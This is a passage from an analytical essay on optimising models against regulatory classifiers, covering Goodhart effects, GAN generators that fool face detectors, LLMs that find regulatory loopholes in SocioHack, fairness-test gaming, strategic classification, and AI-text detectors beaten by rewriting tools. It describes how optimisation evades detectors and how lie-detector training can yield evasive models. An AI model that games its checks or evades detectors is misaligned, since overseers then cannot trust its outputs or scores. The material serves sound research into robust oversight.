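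Optimising against the classifier at first reduces the violating share, from 92% to a minimum of about 47% near b = 0.19. Compliant items outnumber missed violations four to one in the original output, so they receive most of the early shift away from flagged output. After that, little flagged output is left to convert, and the extra 0.2 moves the model from compliant items to missed violations. The violating share then rises, but the flag rate keeps falling, so the rise cannot be detected from the flag rate alone.

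Without the extra 0.2, that later stage doesn't occur. Compliant items and missed violations receive the same reward, so their ratio stays constant and missed violations remain one fifth of unflagged output however small b becomes. At b = 0.1, about 80% of the output complies, a large improvement on 8%. Training doesn't remove the remaining missed violations because doing so would move the model further from the original without increasing its reward. The case for decay under a content rule therefore depends heavily on demand for the forbidden material, and a fixed classifier can have a lasting benefit where users are indifferent to that material.

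A more accurate classifier delays the decay but does not prevent it. In the example, missed violations overtake compliant items once the drift penalty b drops below 0.144. If the classifier missed 0.2% of the original output instead of 2%, the threshold would be 0.054. Lowering b to a little over a third of its value therefore cancels a tenfold improvement in the classifier. Under the formula, an output with zero probability in the original model stays at zero, but language models give almost every text some probability, however small.

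An origin rule is a harder case. Suppose a generator adds no marks, and a forensic detector flags 98% of its output. The other 2% is also machine-made, so training has no compliant output to move towards. Even with no extra reward for violations, 75% of the output passes the detector at b = 0.2 and 99.8% at b = 0.1, all of it unmarked. Under this kind of rule, a penalty for flagged items is enough to cause the decay, even if no customers want forbidden content.

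### Optimisation without intent

The reward in the formula can be anything that makes some outputs more likely to survive than others, and nobody has to want to evade the classifier. For example, a developer might remove every flagged item from its training data, believing that this makes the next model safer. Korbak and colleagues describe a yes-or-no version of the formula, which multiplies an output's probability by 1 if it is acceptable and by 0 if it isn't, then rescales the probabilities. In the example, the filter leaves 80% compliant items and 20% missed violations, the same mix that very hard optimisation produces when violations get no extra reward.

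If the developer also gives popular items more weight in training, popularity can supply the extra 0.2. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) connects reinforcement learning that has a drift penalty to reward-weighted fine-tuning, which is ordinary training where better-rewarded examples count for more. An engineer who filters a dataset and then weights it by user ratings may think of this process as data cleaning.

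The effect can build up over several generations of models. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model trains on people's favourite outputs from the previous one. In their mathematical model, a person sees K candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r). As K becomes very large, one round of choosing and retraining multiplies every output's probability by exp(r), up to rescaling. After t rounds the multiplier is exp(t × r), which is the drift-penalty formula with b = 1/t.

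Five rounds therefore correspond to b = 0.2 and ten to b = 0.1. On a platform where flagged posts mostly disappear, users slightly prefer posts that break the rule, and each new model trains on the posts that survive, missed violations can accumulate without any developer trying to beat the classifier. With preferences as strong as those in the worked example, they would make up 36% of the output after five generations and 65% after ten.

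This equivalence holds only in an idealised limit. With K candidates, a single round can multiply an output's probability by at most K, and image services typically offer four. Developers also add fresh data made by people. Ferbach and colleagues prove that this keeps the model within a fixed distance of the reference data, provided that the share of curated output is small enough (below a quarter with four candidates per choice).

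They also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers used a fixed classifier with 92% accuracy to select 2,500 of them for retraining. When the selection favoured images that the classifier classified as aeroplanes, aeroplanes dominated the output within ten rounds. Another run favoured any image on which the classifier was confident, whatever its class. This should have kept the classes balanced, but their shares drifted further apart with each round because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When the researchers mixed real images into the retraining data, the classes stayed roughly equal. The reward in these runs was not a compliance score, but a compliance filter selects in the same way and would pass its own biases on to the generator.

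Choosing between finished models is also a form of optimisation. Suppose a developer trains a hundred versions for ordinary commercial reasons, none of them against the classifier, and releases the one with the lowest flag rate. Selecting for a low flag rate favours both versions that produce few violations and versions whose violations the classifier misses.

### Conditions under which a proxy stays harmless

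The damage from such a choice depends on the classifier's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, using the earlier model M = G + error, where M is the score and G the true goal. Here, a high M means that an item or a model looks compliant. The candidates can be research papers, plans or the weights of a neural network, so the analysis covers the choice between versions. The selector keeps only the top fraction of candidates by M, and the question is whether M is still informative about G among them.

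How strictly a developer can select on the score before it stops helping depends mainly on how common large errors are. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, a score that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal remains informative until the developer keeps only about one candidate in 50 billion. If large errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a much stricter rule of thumb. At the same correlation, keeping fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is just under half. Safely keeping only the top 1%, as a developer does when picking the best of a hundred versions, requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is approximate, and in one of their cases, where extreme values of the goal were also more common, the damage began only under much stricter selection.

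Their simulation of a recommendation system shows that a score can correlate well with the true goal and still select a setting far worse than the best one. The score underestimated how habit-forming the recommendations were, but its correlation with the true goal was 0.8 across 100,000 candidate settings. The setting with the best score achieved 986 on the true goal, while the best available setting would have achieved 56,539. The researchers say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems.

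Majka and El-Mhamdi, whose benign and strong cases appeared earlier, distinguish four outcomes as the selector pushes the score higher.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal | A case in which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum, and the score stays informative | Thick-tailed goal, thin-tailed independent error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, although the score stops ranking the top candidates | Goal and error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more |
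| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Thin-tailed goal, thick-tailed independent error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Thin-tailed goal, thick-tailed error that is largest where the goal is low |

Their main advance is to drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. For bell curves, the earlier formula for the expected goal above a high score m becomes m × (A + C)/(A + B + 2C), where A and B are the variances of goal and error and C is their covariance. If A is larger than B, the fraction is always positive, so raising the score raises the expected goal. Otherwise it can be negative. With A = 1, B = 4 and C = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. This would happen with a content classifier if its errors were large and mostly favoured the worst items.

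Dependence can also make thin tails unsafe. In the paper's strong case, the expected goal shrinks towards zero like 1/m^(k−1), where m is the score and a larger k means a thinner tail. Doubling the score divides the expected goal by 4 if k is 3, but by 16 if k is 5. When extreme errors are that rare, a very high score almost certainly comes from a candidate with a goal near zero.

The drift penalty keeps the model near outputs that people have checked. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this prevents the worst outcomes if the error is independent of the goal and both have thin tails. Performance on the true goal then rises without limit as b shrinks. If the error has a thick tail, however, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no drift and be no better than the original.

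Suppose one in every thousand of a model's answers has an error of 1,000, which raises its average score by about 1. If errors that large have a probability of one in a billion under the original model, the KL divergence from that model is only about 0.01. If the original model's errors follow a standard bell curve, errors that large are so improbable that the divergence is about 500.

Most regulatory classifiers avoid this particular failure because their scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits the size of any error. A developer that optimises the raw total behind the score would lose that protection. Even with limited errors, a model can learn to produce mostly violations, as it does in the worked example, where the reward never exceeds 1.2. This happens there because the classifier's errors depend on the type of item. They all occur on violating items, which users pay extra for.

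Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which selecting for high scores fails solely because the error depends on the goal. The goal follows a standard bell curve, and the error averages zero at every level of the goal, but errors occur only for candidates of middling quality, where they are twice as spread out as the goal. The highest scores then come from middling candidates with lucky errors, and the expected goal among the top scorers falls back to the overall average. Checking that a classifier is unbiased at every level of quality would not reveal the problem. When they sampled scores from two open reward models, the tails looked mostly thin, but they think error and goal are probably not independent in practice.

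A classifier may also leave something out altogether. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who found conditions under which optimising any proxy that omits one attribute of what people value leads to catastrophe. An abuse filter that checks captions but not pictures would be a modest example.

All these conditions apply to the candidates that the selector chooses from. A trained generator produces more of whatever has passed before, so a regulator who tests the classifier only on ordinary posts has not measured its errors on the generator's output.

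The remaining option is to limit the amount of optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, however little information about the true goal a proxy contains, some proxy will still improve on the status quo if the system optimising it is sufficiently constrained. In the worked example, the best stopping point is near b = 0.19, where 53% of the output complies. But the developer chooses b and has a reason to optimise further, because the average reward per item rises from 1.00 there to 1.13 at b = 0.1. To find the best stopping point, the regulator would have to measure violations without relying on the classifier.

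## What happened when models were optimised against classifiers and rules

At the end of the worked example, the regulator still needed a way to count violations without relying on its own classifier. Researchers can arrange this in a laboratory, where they can compare a score with the truth because they know which images a machine made, which loopholes a legislature later closed, or that two job applicants have identical qualifications.

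### Face generators and the classifiers they fooled

Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, trained image generators and classifiers in alternating rounds. They began with a pool of ordinary generative adversarial networks (GANs) and trained separate classifiers to tell the pool's images from real ones. Next, they trained new generators from scratch, each to fool both its own discriminator and a frozen classifier from every earlier round. They then trained new classifiers on the new images and repeated the cycle.

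The frozen classifiers play the regulator's part here, while the discriminator keeps the images realistic.

To find out whether a generator had learned to evade classifiers in general, Pathak and Dufour tested it on held-out classifiers, which were not used in its training and were trained on images from a different set of generators.

A small network that drew handwritten digits could fool the classifier it trained against once that classifier had enough weight in training, but held-out classifiers still recognised its output. Increasing that weight further ruined the digits.

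StyleGAN2, a much larger network that was then among the best at generating faces, did far better. It learned to fool its classifier early in training, even when the classifier had only a thousandth of the discriminator's weight, and its images did not get worse. The table shows how often held-out classifiers detected these images. Pathak and Dufour used three standard classifier designs and averaged each figure over ten generators and ten classifiers. All the classifiers correctly identified at least 98% of real photographs.

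| Held-out classifier | Generator trained to fool a ResNet-50 | Generator trained to fool an Inception-v3 | Generator trained to fool a MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

A generator that could fool one ResNet-50 could fool practically any other. A generator trained against one MobileNetV2 classifier fooled another only about half the time, and the 41% in the table is an average over very different cases. Within a group of six of the ten MobileNetV2 classifiers, each member detected 22% or less of the images from a generator trained against any other member. But every member of that group caught at least 98% of the images from generators trained against two of the classifiers outside it.

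Pathak and Dufour explain this by the flaws, or artefacts, that generated images share. Independently trained copies of StyleGAN2 leave largely the same artefacts. ResNet-50 has about ten times as many adjustable weights as MobileNetV2, and they suggest that each ResNet-50 therefore learns most of the artefacts, so any two rely on nearly the same ones. A MobileNetV2 learns only some, and another MobileNetV2 may learn others. According to their conference slides, training a generator against about ten MobileNetV2 classifiers at once was enough for it to evade new ones too. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are about equally large and still seem to rely on different artefacts.

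Evasion therefore transfers between classifiers to the extent that they detect the same flaws. A regulator that keeps a second classifier in reserve, to check whether a low flag rate is genuine, would learn little from it if it has the same design and similar training data as the first. A classifier of another design is a better check, but its accuracy also falls. All three designs were extremely accurate on ordinary StyleGAN2 images, yet after a generator had trained against one design, the others missed between 26% and 69% of its images. Pathak and Dufour count a classifier as fooled only if it catches 20% or less of a generator's images, a threshold they call arbitrary, so a classifier that they do not count as fooled may still miss most of them.

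Evasion also carried over only partly to other detectors in a 2026 shared task on text. In *Residuals of Humanity*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) trained a language model against a stand-in detector and raised the share of its texts that passed from 1.5% to 98.5% (65 of 66), largely through simpler language. They ranked only sixth and seventh against detectors not used in training.

### Five rounds of retraining

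Retraining restored detection, at least at first. In each of five rounds, Pathak and Dufour trained ResNet-50 classifiers on that round's faces and tested them on faces from generators the classifiers had not seen. The detection rates were 99.3%, 99.6%, 95.7%, 93.1% and 85.8%. Classifiers from earlier rounds caught at most 5.3% of the new images. The decline in the later rounds may be the start of a trend, as Pathak and Dufour tentatively suggest, but results in the fifth and final round varied a lot between trials.

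Detection recovered because, when training ruled out one set of artefacts, independently trained generators mostly moved to the same new set. A classifier trained on fifteen of these generators could therefore recognise others.

However, a new classifier could not replace an old one. Classifiers from the second round onwards caught fewer than 1% of the images from the original generators, which had not been trained to evade detection. When Pathak and Dufour required generators to fool only the most recent classifier, the generators again produced artefacts that the classifier from two rounds earlier could detect. A regulator would therefore have to run every past version as well as the current one, and the false alarms would add up, as they do with several providers' detectors. The classifiers in this part of the experiment wrongly flagged up to 5% of real photographs, so five of them together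 could flag about 23% if their errors were independent.

The experiment also made detection easier than it would be for a regulator. Pathak and Dufour knew which generators were in use, could draw unlimited labelled images from them, and used only one generator design and one collection of faces. A regulator would first have to notice that a new generator was evading detection and then collect examples of its output. The leading image generators now mostly use other designs, and Pathak and Dufour did not test whether their findings extend even to other GANs. The detection rates are therefore out of date, although the explanation of why evasion carries over does not obviously depend on the type of generator.

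### Models rewarded for high scores under written rules

A model can also optimise against the text of a rule. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulatory environments in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations that had contained a loophole, a way to comply with the wording while defeating the purpose. The researchers used each regulation as it stood before the authorities amended it, and kept the amendments as an answer key. Another 20 environments contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell those in invented worlds.

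A language model reads the regulation and the scoring rules and writes a plan to get a high score. The prompt doesn't mention loopholes. A second language model, the simulator, matches the plan to a fixed list of possible actions, works out their consequences from written rules that the first model cannot see, and calculates a score. Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a new rule, called a patch, to close it and adds the patch to the next prompt.

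Training used reinforcement learning, the method described earlier for generators that receive only verdicts. In each environment, the model wrote six plans per round for ten rounds, or 60 in total. A plan that violated a patch or made no sense received no reward. Any other plan received a base reward of 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank within the round.

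Liu and colleagues compared this with three ways of generating the same number of plans (60) without training. The simplest was to sample all of them at once from the original model. The second was to prompt the model repeatedly with the growing list of patches. The third was an evolutionary search, in which the model combined and altered its own earlier plans. Recall is the share of the answer key's amendments that at least one plan matched, averaged over environments, and precision is the share of the resulting strategies that matched an amendment.

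| Method | Recall, real regulations | Precision, real regulations | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling all at once | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the real regulations, reinforcement learning had the best recall and precision. But the model already matched more than half of the amendments before reinforcement learning, which added only 7.5 percentage points of recall. Much of the apparent discovery may be recall of pretraining data, which probably covered these loopholes and their repairs because they are public record. In one environment, the strategies appeared in roughly the order of the real reforms and then matched reforms that legislators had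 proposed but not passed, which could also happen if the pretraining data included the debates.

Reinforcement learning did worse than plain sampling in the invented worlds, which are the better test of this because no model can have read about them. Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the design of the planted environments, each of which focuses on a single loophole, so a long search finds little more. They also have evidence that models can learn a general skill. A model trained only on the real regulations later beat models trained directly on the planted and invented environments by more than 15 points of recall, although that figure comes from its best checkpoint and so somewhat overstates its performance.

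### Penalties, drift and patches

Liu and colleagues tried to make loopholes less attractive by scaling the penalties in the scoring rules from zero to twenty times their original size. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found. This is weaker evidence about real fines than it seems, because the reward depended only on a plan's rank and on whether it set a record, so a larger penalty mattered only if it changed the order of the plans.

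A penalty for drifting from the original model, which slowed the decay in the earlier worked example, had almost no effect in the three environments where it was tested. Average recall was 70% without the penalty and between 67% and 73% with it. This makes sense if the original model can already produce these strategies, since staying close to that model wouldn't remove them. Making the model's sampling less random helped most, but only lowered recall to 57%.

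To test whether patching would eventually close every loophole, Liu and colleagues extended five of the real environments from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding loopholes to the end, between 12 and 65 per environment, while the system added between 12 and 58 rules. Scores mostly peaked early. Many later plans scored poorly and kept the old mechanism but reworded it to look more compliant with the patches.

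The patches did have an effect. In the last round the pass rate was zero in four of the five environments and 17% in the other. Liu and colleagues also attribute the failure to the patches, many of which addressed the visible way of earning points but left the mechanism behind it intact. A language model wrote the patches after each success, without consulting anyone. A legislature might do better by redrafting the underlying rule, or it might take years to act. The simulation can't show which is more likely.

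The model was trained in an entirely artificial setting. The same commercial language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the institutions, wrote the patches and judged whether a strategy matched an amendment. In Liu and colleagues' checks, human annotators agreed with the judge on 93 of 100 pairs of strategy and amendment. They rejected three of the 50 pairs it had called matches, and in all three the plan simply did what the amendment required. They also accepted 90% of the simulator's readings of what a plan proposed to do, and 86% of those that recorded any action. These checks make the matching credible, but they can't show that a strategy would work against a real agency with inspectors and courts. Liu and colleagues present the results as evidence for a mechanism and make no claim about real-world damage.

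### Models that pass a fairness test and still discriminate

A test can also fail when nobody has trained a model to pass it. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) reports four case studies in which tests that a company might use to show that its model does not discriminate gave misleading results.

In one experiment, researchers generated 250 fictitious résumés for a social work post and made four copies of each, identical except for a name and email address that suggested a white, Black, Asian or Hispanic applicant. Five language models then summarised them for a hiring manager. The fairness test compared the quality of summaries across the groups using ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Every model passed, with scores differing by no more than 0.02 between groups. Llama-2-7B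 had the highest average score, so a company would have had good reason to choose it. But when another language model played the hiring manager and read Llama-2-7B's summaries, it invited white applicants to interview at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic applicants with the same résumés, a difference of roughly a dozen out of 250. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, whose ROUGE scores were slightly lower, the largest gap was under 2 points.

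To check whether the bias came from the simulated manager, Zollo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names and added the names afterwards. The bias fell considerably, so most of it came from the summaries. A human manager might have chosen differently, and the researchers do not claim to simulate hiring realistically. Their point is that summaries can earn equal ROUGE scores and still lead to unequal treatment. Measures closer to the decision, such as a summary's length, its tone and whether it mentioned qualities the job needs, would have favoured Gemma-2-2B.

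Their case study on red teaming, in which testers attack a model with prompts meant to provoke bad output, found that the choice of attacker can determine the result. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 prompts designed to draw out offensive statements about women, and four chatbots answered them. With all the attackers' results combined, Llama3-8B was the least safe chatbot. But a company that had used only Mistral-7B as its attacker, a reasonable choice, would have concluded that Llama3-8B was the safest.

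The length of the conversation had a similar effect. Zollo and colleagues placed prompts designed to provoke abuse of gay people after up to five ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health. Gemma-2-2B did worse than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the attack was the only message, but consistently better when other exchanges came first.

In the remaining case, the user changes a setting after the test. Users of Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, can adjust its guidance scale. At a value of 3, a classifier for sexual content gave similar scores to pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women. At 7 and above, the scores for Latina women were far higher than the others, which had hardly changed. A developer could honestly report the result at 3 but would have no control over users who later raised the setting to 7.

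### Telling gaming from mismeasurement

In the case studies by Zollo and colleagues, the tests measured the wrong thing, or measured it under conditions that did not match actual use. No model had learned to pass them. Gaming moves a score only in the developer's favour, but these errors can go in either direction, and the single-message test made Gemma-2-2B look worse than it was.

Mismeasurement becomes gaming when someone chooses among the results. A company that tries all seven attackers and reports the most flattering result improves its score without improving its chatbot. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the deliberate version, in which a developer runs many fairness metrics, publishes the favourable ones and suppresses the rest. Zollo and colleagues use a broader term, d-hacking (short for discrimination hacking), from Black, Gillis and Hall's *D-Hacking* (2024). It also covers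 developers who arrive at a flattering test in good faith, for example by adjusting the set-up until the numbers look sensible, and whose published reports would look the same as those of developers who did it deliberately.

Training can also produce gaming that nobody intended. In SocioHack, models often refused when asked to find and use a loophole, but they almost never refused when asked to get a high score, and their plans still exploited loopholes. A developer could ask for a high score without intending any evasion. How often this would happen in ordinary training is unclear, because Liu and colleagues chose rules that they knew had loopholes. Optimisation against a detector does not always lead to evasion. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector produced honest models under some conditions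 and evasive ones under others, depending partly on the detector's accuracy.

An enforcer can look for gaming without knowing anyone's intentions. If a model does much better on the test that carries the penalty than on comparable tests it has never been exposed to, optimisation is the likely reason. The German banks showed this pattern, with default estimates that were too low only where they determined the capital charge. The comparison tests must differ enough from the original. If Pathak and Dufour had checked their ResNet-50 results only with more ResNet-50 classifiers, all of them would have classified the faces as real.

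## The case for classifiers that are retrained and costly to game

Even in the last round of Pathak and Dufour's experiment, retrained classifiers caught most of the new faces, while older ones caught very few. A regulator that keeps retraining its classifier is therefore much better placed than one that publishes a classifier and never updates it. A regulator can also allow for gaming when it first sets the threshold. People who defend classifiers on these grounds need to show only that evasion usually isn't worth it, not that it is impossible.

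### Spam filtering as a game

Spam filters are the obvious precedent. Spammers have attacked them for decades, yet most people with an email account still depend on one. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled the contest as a game in which both sides have costs. The spammer gains when a message gets through but incurs a cost with every change made to disguise it. At some point the spammer stops, because an email disguised too heavily to sell anything isn't worth sending.

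The filter in Dalvi and colleagues' study was naive Bayes, then the standard design for spam filters. It weights each word by how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail, so the easiest way for a spammer to evade it is to pad the message with words that are common in legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues therefore built a second filter that accounts for this padding. For each message that looks legitimate, it works out which spam messages a spammer would have altered to produce it, and counts their combined probability as evidence of spam.

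They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add or replace up to 20 words in each spam message.

| What the spammer does | Spam missed by the ordinary filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the adversary-aware filter (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Swaps words for synonyms | 408 | 164 |

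Gaming defeated the ordinary filter but did no damage to the second filter when the spammer only added words. The second filter achieved this without raising more false alarms. It wrongly flagged no legitimate messages in the first attack and one in the second, while the ordinary filter had wrongly flagged two before any gaming.

The result makes the filter look better than it would in practice, because each side knew the other's costs and the filter's designers knew exactly how the spammer would choose words, while the spammer assumed that nobody expected an attack. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue, with a simplified spammer who studied each new filter, the two sides never settled. Words that had helped spam get through appeared in so much spam that they stopped helping, so the spammer dropped them. In the next round's data, those words appeared mostly in legitimate mail,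 which made them useful again. The filter's performance swung between two levels but stayed well above the ordinary filter's in every round. SocioHack's patches also failed to end the game in a hundred rounds, but a regulator may accept that if it catches most violations in the meantime.

Dalvi and colleagues expected that people would always have to intervene. The survival of spam filtering is also weaker evidence for AI detection than it seems, because mail providers use information outside the message, such as the sending server's record, which a spammer can't change by rewording the text. A detector that reads only an essay lacks such information.

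### Setting the threshold before anyone games it

Retraining responds to gaming after it has happened. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, asked what a classifier's owner should do beforehand. In their model, the owner publishes a classifier first. The other party sees it and changes the item if passing is worth more than the change costs. Changing the item doesn't alter its true status: parents who fill the attic with unread books because a school counts books at home have not made their child a better student. The owner wants the classifier that will be most accurate after everyone has responded. (Hardt and colleagues also hoped to show when a classifier could do without secrecy, which they considered unreliable.)

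Suppose items with a score above 0.5 break the rule, avoiding a flag is worth €100, and each 0.01 off the score costs €4. Lowering a score by 0.25 then costs exactly €100, so nobody will pay to lower it further. If the regulator flags everything above 0.5, violations with scores up to 0.75 can be brought down to the threshold for €100 or less. If it flags everything above 0.25, a violation would have to drop by more than 0.25 to pass, which would cost more than €100. Compliant items, which score 0.5 or less, can still get through, so the classifier makes no mistakes.

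But honest authors whose compliant items score between 0.25 and 0.5 now have to pay as well. An author whose item scores 0.45 must spend €80 to bring it down to 0.25. The table assumes that compliant scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 and violating scores from 0.5 to 1.

| Flag scores above | Violations that pass | Compliant items that must pay to pass | Average cost over all compliant items |
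|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | none | €0 |
| 0.4 | 30% | 20% | €4 |
| 0.25 | none | 50% | €25 |

Most regulators would not know the cost of gaming this precisely. Hardt and colleagues tested a version of their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the cost was substantially wrong and only a little gaming took place.

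Their method is efficient if the cost of a change is roughly a value for the finished item minus a value for the original. The best classifier is then a threshold on that scale, which the owner can find by testing different thresholds on labelled examples. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that local optima, classifiers that no small change would improve, can also be hard to find. These are worst-case results, so a regulator may still find a good classifier in practice, but without a guarantee.

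For AI content, it matters more whether gaming the classifier means a real loss on every item. A spammer's email becomes less persuasive each time it is disguised, but a developer can pay once to train a generator against the classifier and then use it for everything. If training costs €1 million and the generator produces 100 million outputs, that is one cent per output. If gaming could profitably lower a score by 0.5, the regulator in the example would have to flag every score above zero, and the method would be useless.

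The remaining disadvantage of gaming a classifier is whatever usefulness the content loses when it is changed to pass. Under a content rule this loss can be large, because an advertisement that tells certain people not to apply stops working once nobody can understand that message. Under an origin rule it may be close to nothing, since an essay that passes as human helps the student at least as much as one that doesn't. So the argument that this loss discourages gaming is considerably stronger for content rules.

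### Who pays for a stricter threshold

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) defined a classifier's social burden as the average minimum cost of passing for people who deserve to pass, shown in the last column of the table above. They proved that if it is costly to look more deserving and free to look less so, any threshold that makes the classifier more accurate under gaming than the ordinary threshold also increases this burden.

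Tightening the threshold partway can still be worthwhile. In the example, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the share of violations that pass from 50% to 30% and costs compliant authors €4 on average. Lowering it the rest of the way to 0.25 stops the remaining 30% but costs them another €21. Milli and colleagues argue that the right choice will usually lie between the two extremes and depend on what is at stake. They also suggest tightening the threshold gradually, because people take time to learn how to game a new classifier.

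Some compliant authors won't change their items, perhaps because they don't know they need to. At a threshold of 0.25, half of all compliant items need changes to pass. If one in ten of those items stays unchanged, the classifier wrongly flags 5% of all compliant items.

The burden can also fall unevenly. Suppose one group of authors must pay €6 instead of €4 to lower a score by 0.01. At a threshold of 0.25, the group's burden is €37.50 per compliant item rather than €25, and compliant items scoring above about 0.42 would cost more than €100 to fix. If nobody in the group pays more than €100, the classifier wrongly flags a sixth of the group's compliant items. At a threshold of 0.4, the difference in burden is only €2, and no compliant item costs more than €100 to fix.

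A group may also start with worse scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that, among borrowers who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Under a simple model of how hard it is to improve a score, each increase in the lender's threshold widened the gap between the two groups in the burden of reaching it. In AI detection, the group at a similar disadvantage is probably people writing in a second language. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026), an exploratory case study, starts from the premise that recurring features make their academic prose predictable, and predictability is one of the main signals detectors use. A case study can explain false positives but can't establish how common they are.

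### When retraining settles down

A regulator that can't work out the right threshold in advance can retrain on whatever content appears, retrain again when the content changes, and hope that the process settles. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when it does. They write θ for the classifier's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people respond to it. Each round of retraining picks the settings with the lowest average loss, a measure of error, on the data that the previous settings produced:

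θ(next) = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ(current))

The process has reached a stable point when retraining returns the settings already in use. Whether it gets there depends on three quantities. The first, ε, measures how far the data move when the settings change by one unit. The second, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones. The third, β, measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the settings change. Retraining converges if

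ε < γ/β

Retraining is guaranteed to converge only if people react weakly to changes in the classifier, compared with how firmly the data determine its best settings. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance. If it is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge.

A small example shows how repeated retraining can either settle or cycle. Suppose a detector gives weight w to a verbal habit of AI text, and generators suppress the habit more as w rises. Let the best weight after retraining be 0.6 − k × w, or zero if that is negative, where k is how strongly generators react. With k = 0.5 and a starting weight of 0, the retrained weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and so on, settling at 0.4. With k = 1.2, they alternate between 0.6 and 0 forever. Dalvi and colleagues saw this cycle with their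 spammer's words.

The reaction is stronger when a classifier is easier to game. In a credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues let borrowers change each feature by ε times the classifier's weight on it, with a larger ε when changes were easier to make. A developer that trains its generator hard against each new version of the classifier reacts about as strongly as anyone could, because a minor update can shift nearly all of the generator's output towards a different weakness. The condition also assumes that the same classifier would always provoke the same response, which stops being true when a new generator has new abilities.

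A stable classifier can still be a poor one. If a generator matched human writing exactly, the best detector would score every text at one half, and retraining would not change that. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable classifier is close to the best possible one under gaming, but their bound on the gap grows with ε, so the guarantee is strongest when generators react weakly to the classifier.

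Later work has relaxed the theorem's conditions. The original version requires a loss with a single well-defined minimum, which neural network training generally lacks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem so that people respond to the network's predictions rather than its internal weights. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the limit on how strongly people may react. It covers any updating method whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single classifier in hindsight. A regulator using such a method could keep all its past versions and pick one at random for each item, and that mixture would be approximately stable. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), this approach can require very many deployed versions, each of which a regulator would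 have to build, test and defend in court. The guarantee still covers only stability, so a mixture that misses most violations could satisfy it.

### Detectors in the field

We can't tell from theory how strong the reaction is. Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, an independent working paper that had not been peer reviewed. They took 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had each of four language models write matching passages. They then put all the AI passages through a commercial tool that rewrites text to avoid detection. The ranges below span the genres and, for AI text, the four models.

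| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed | AI text missed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| Originality.ai | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% | 26–77% |

The open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human text, depending on the genre, and would be indefensible as a regulatory classifier.

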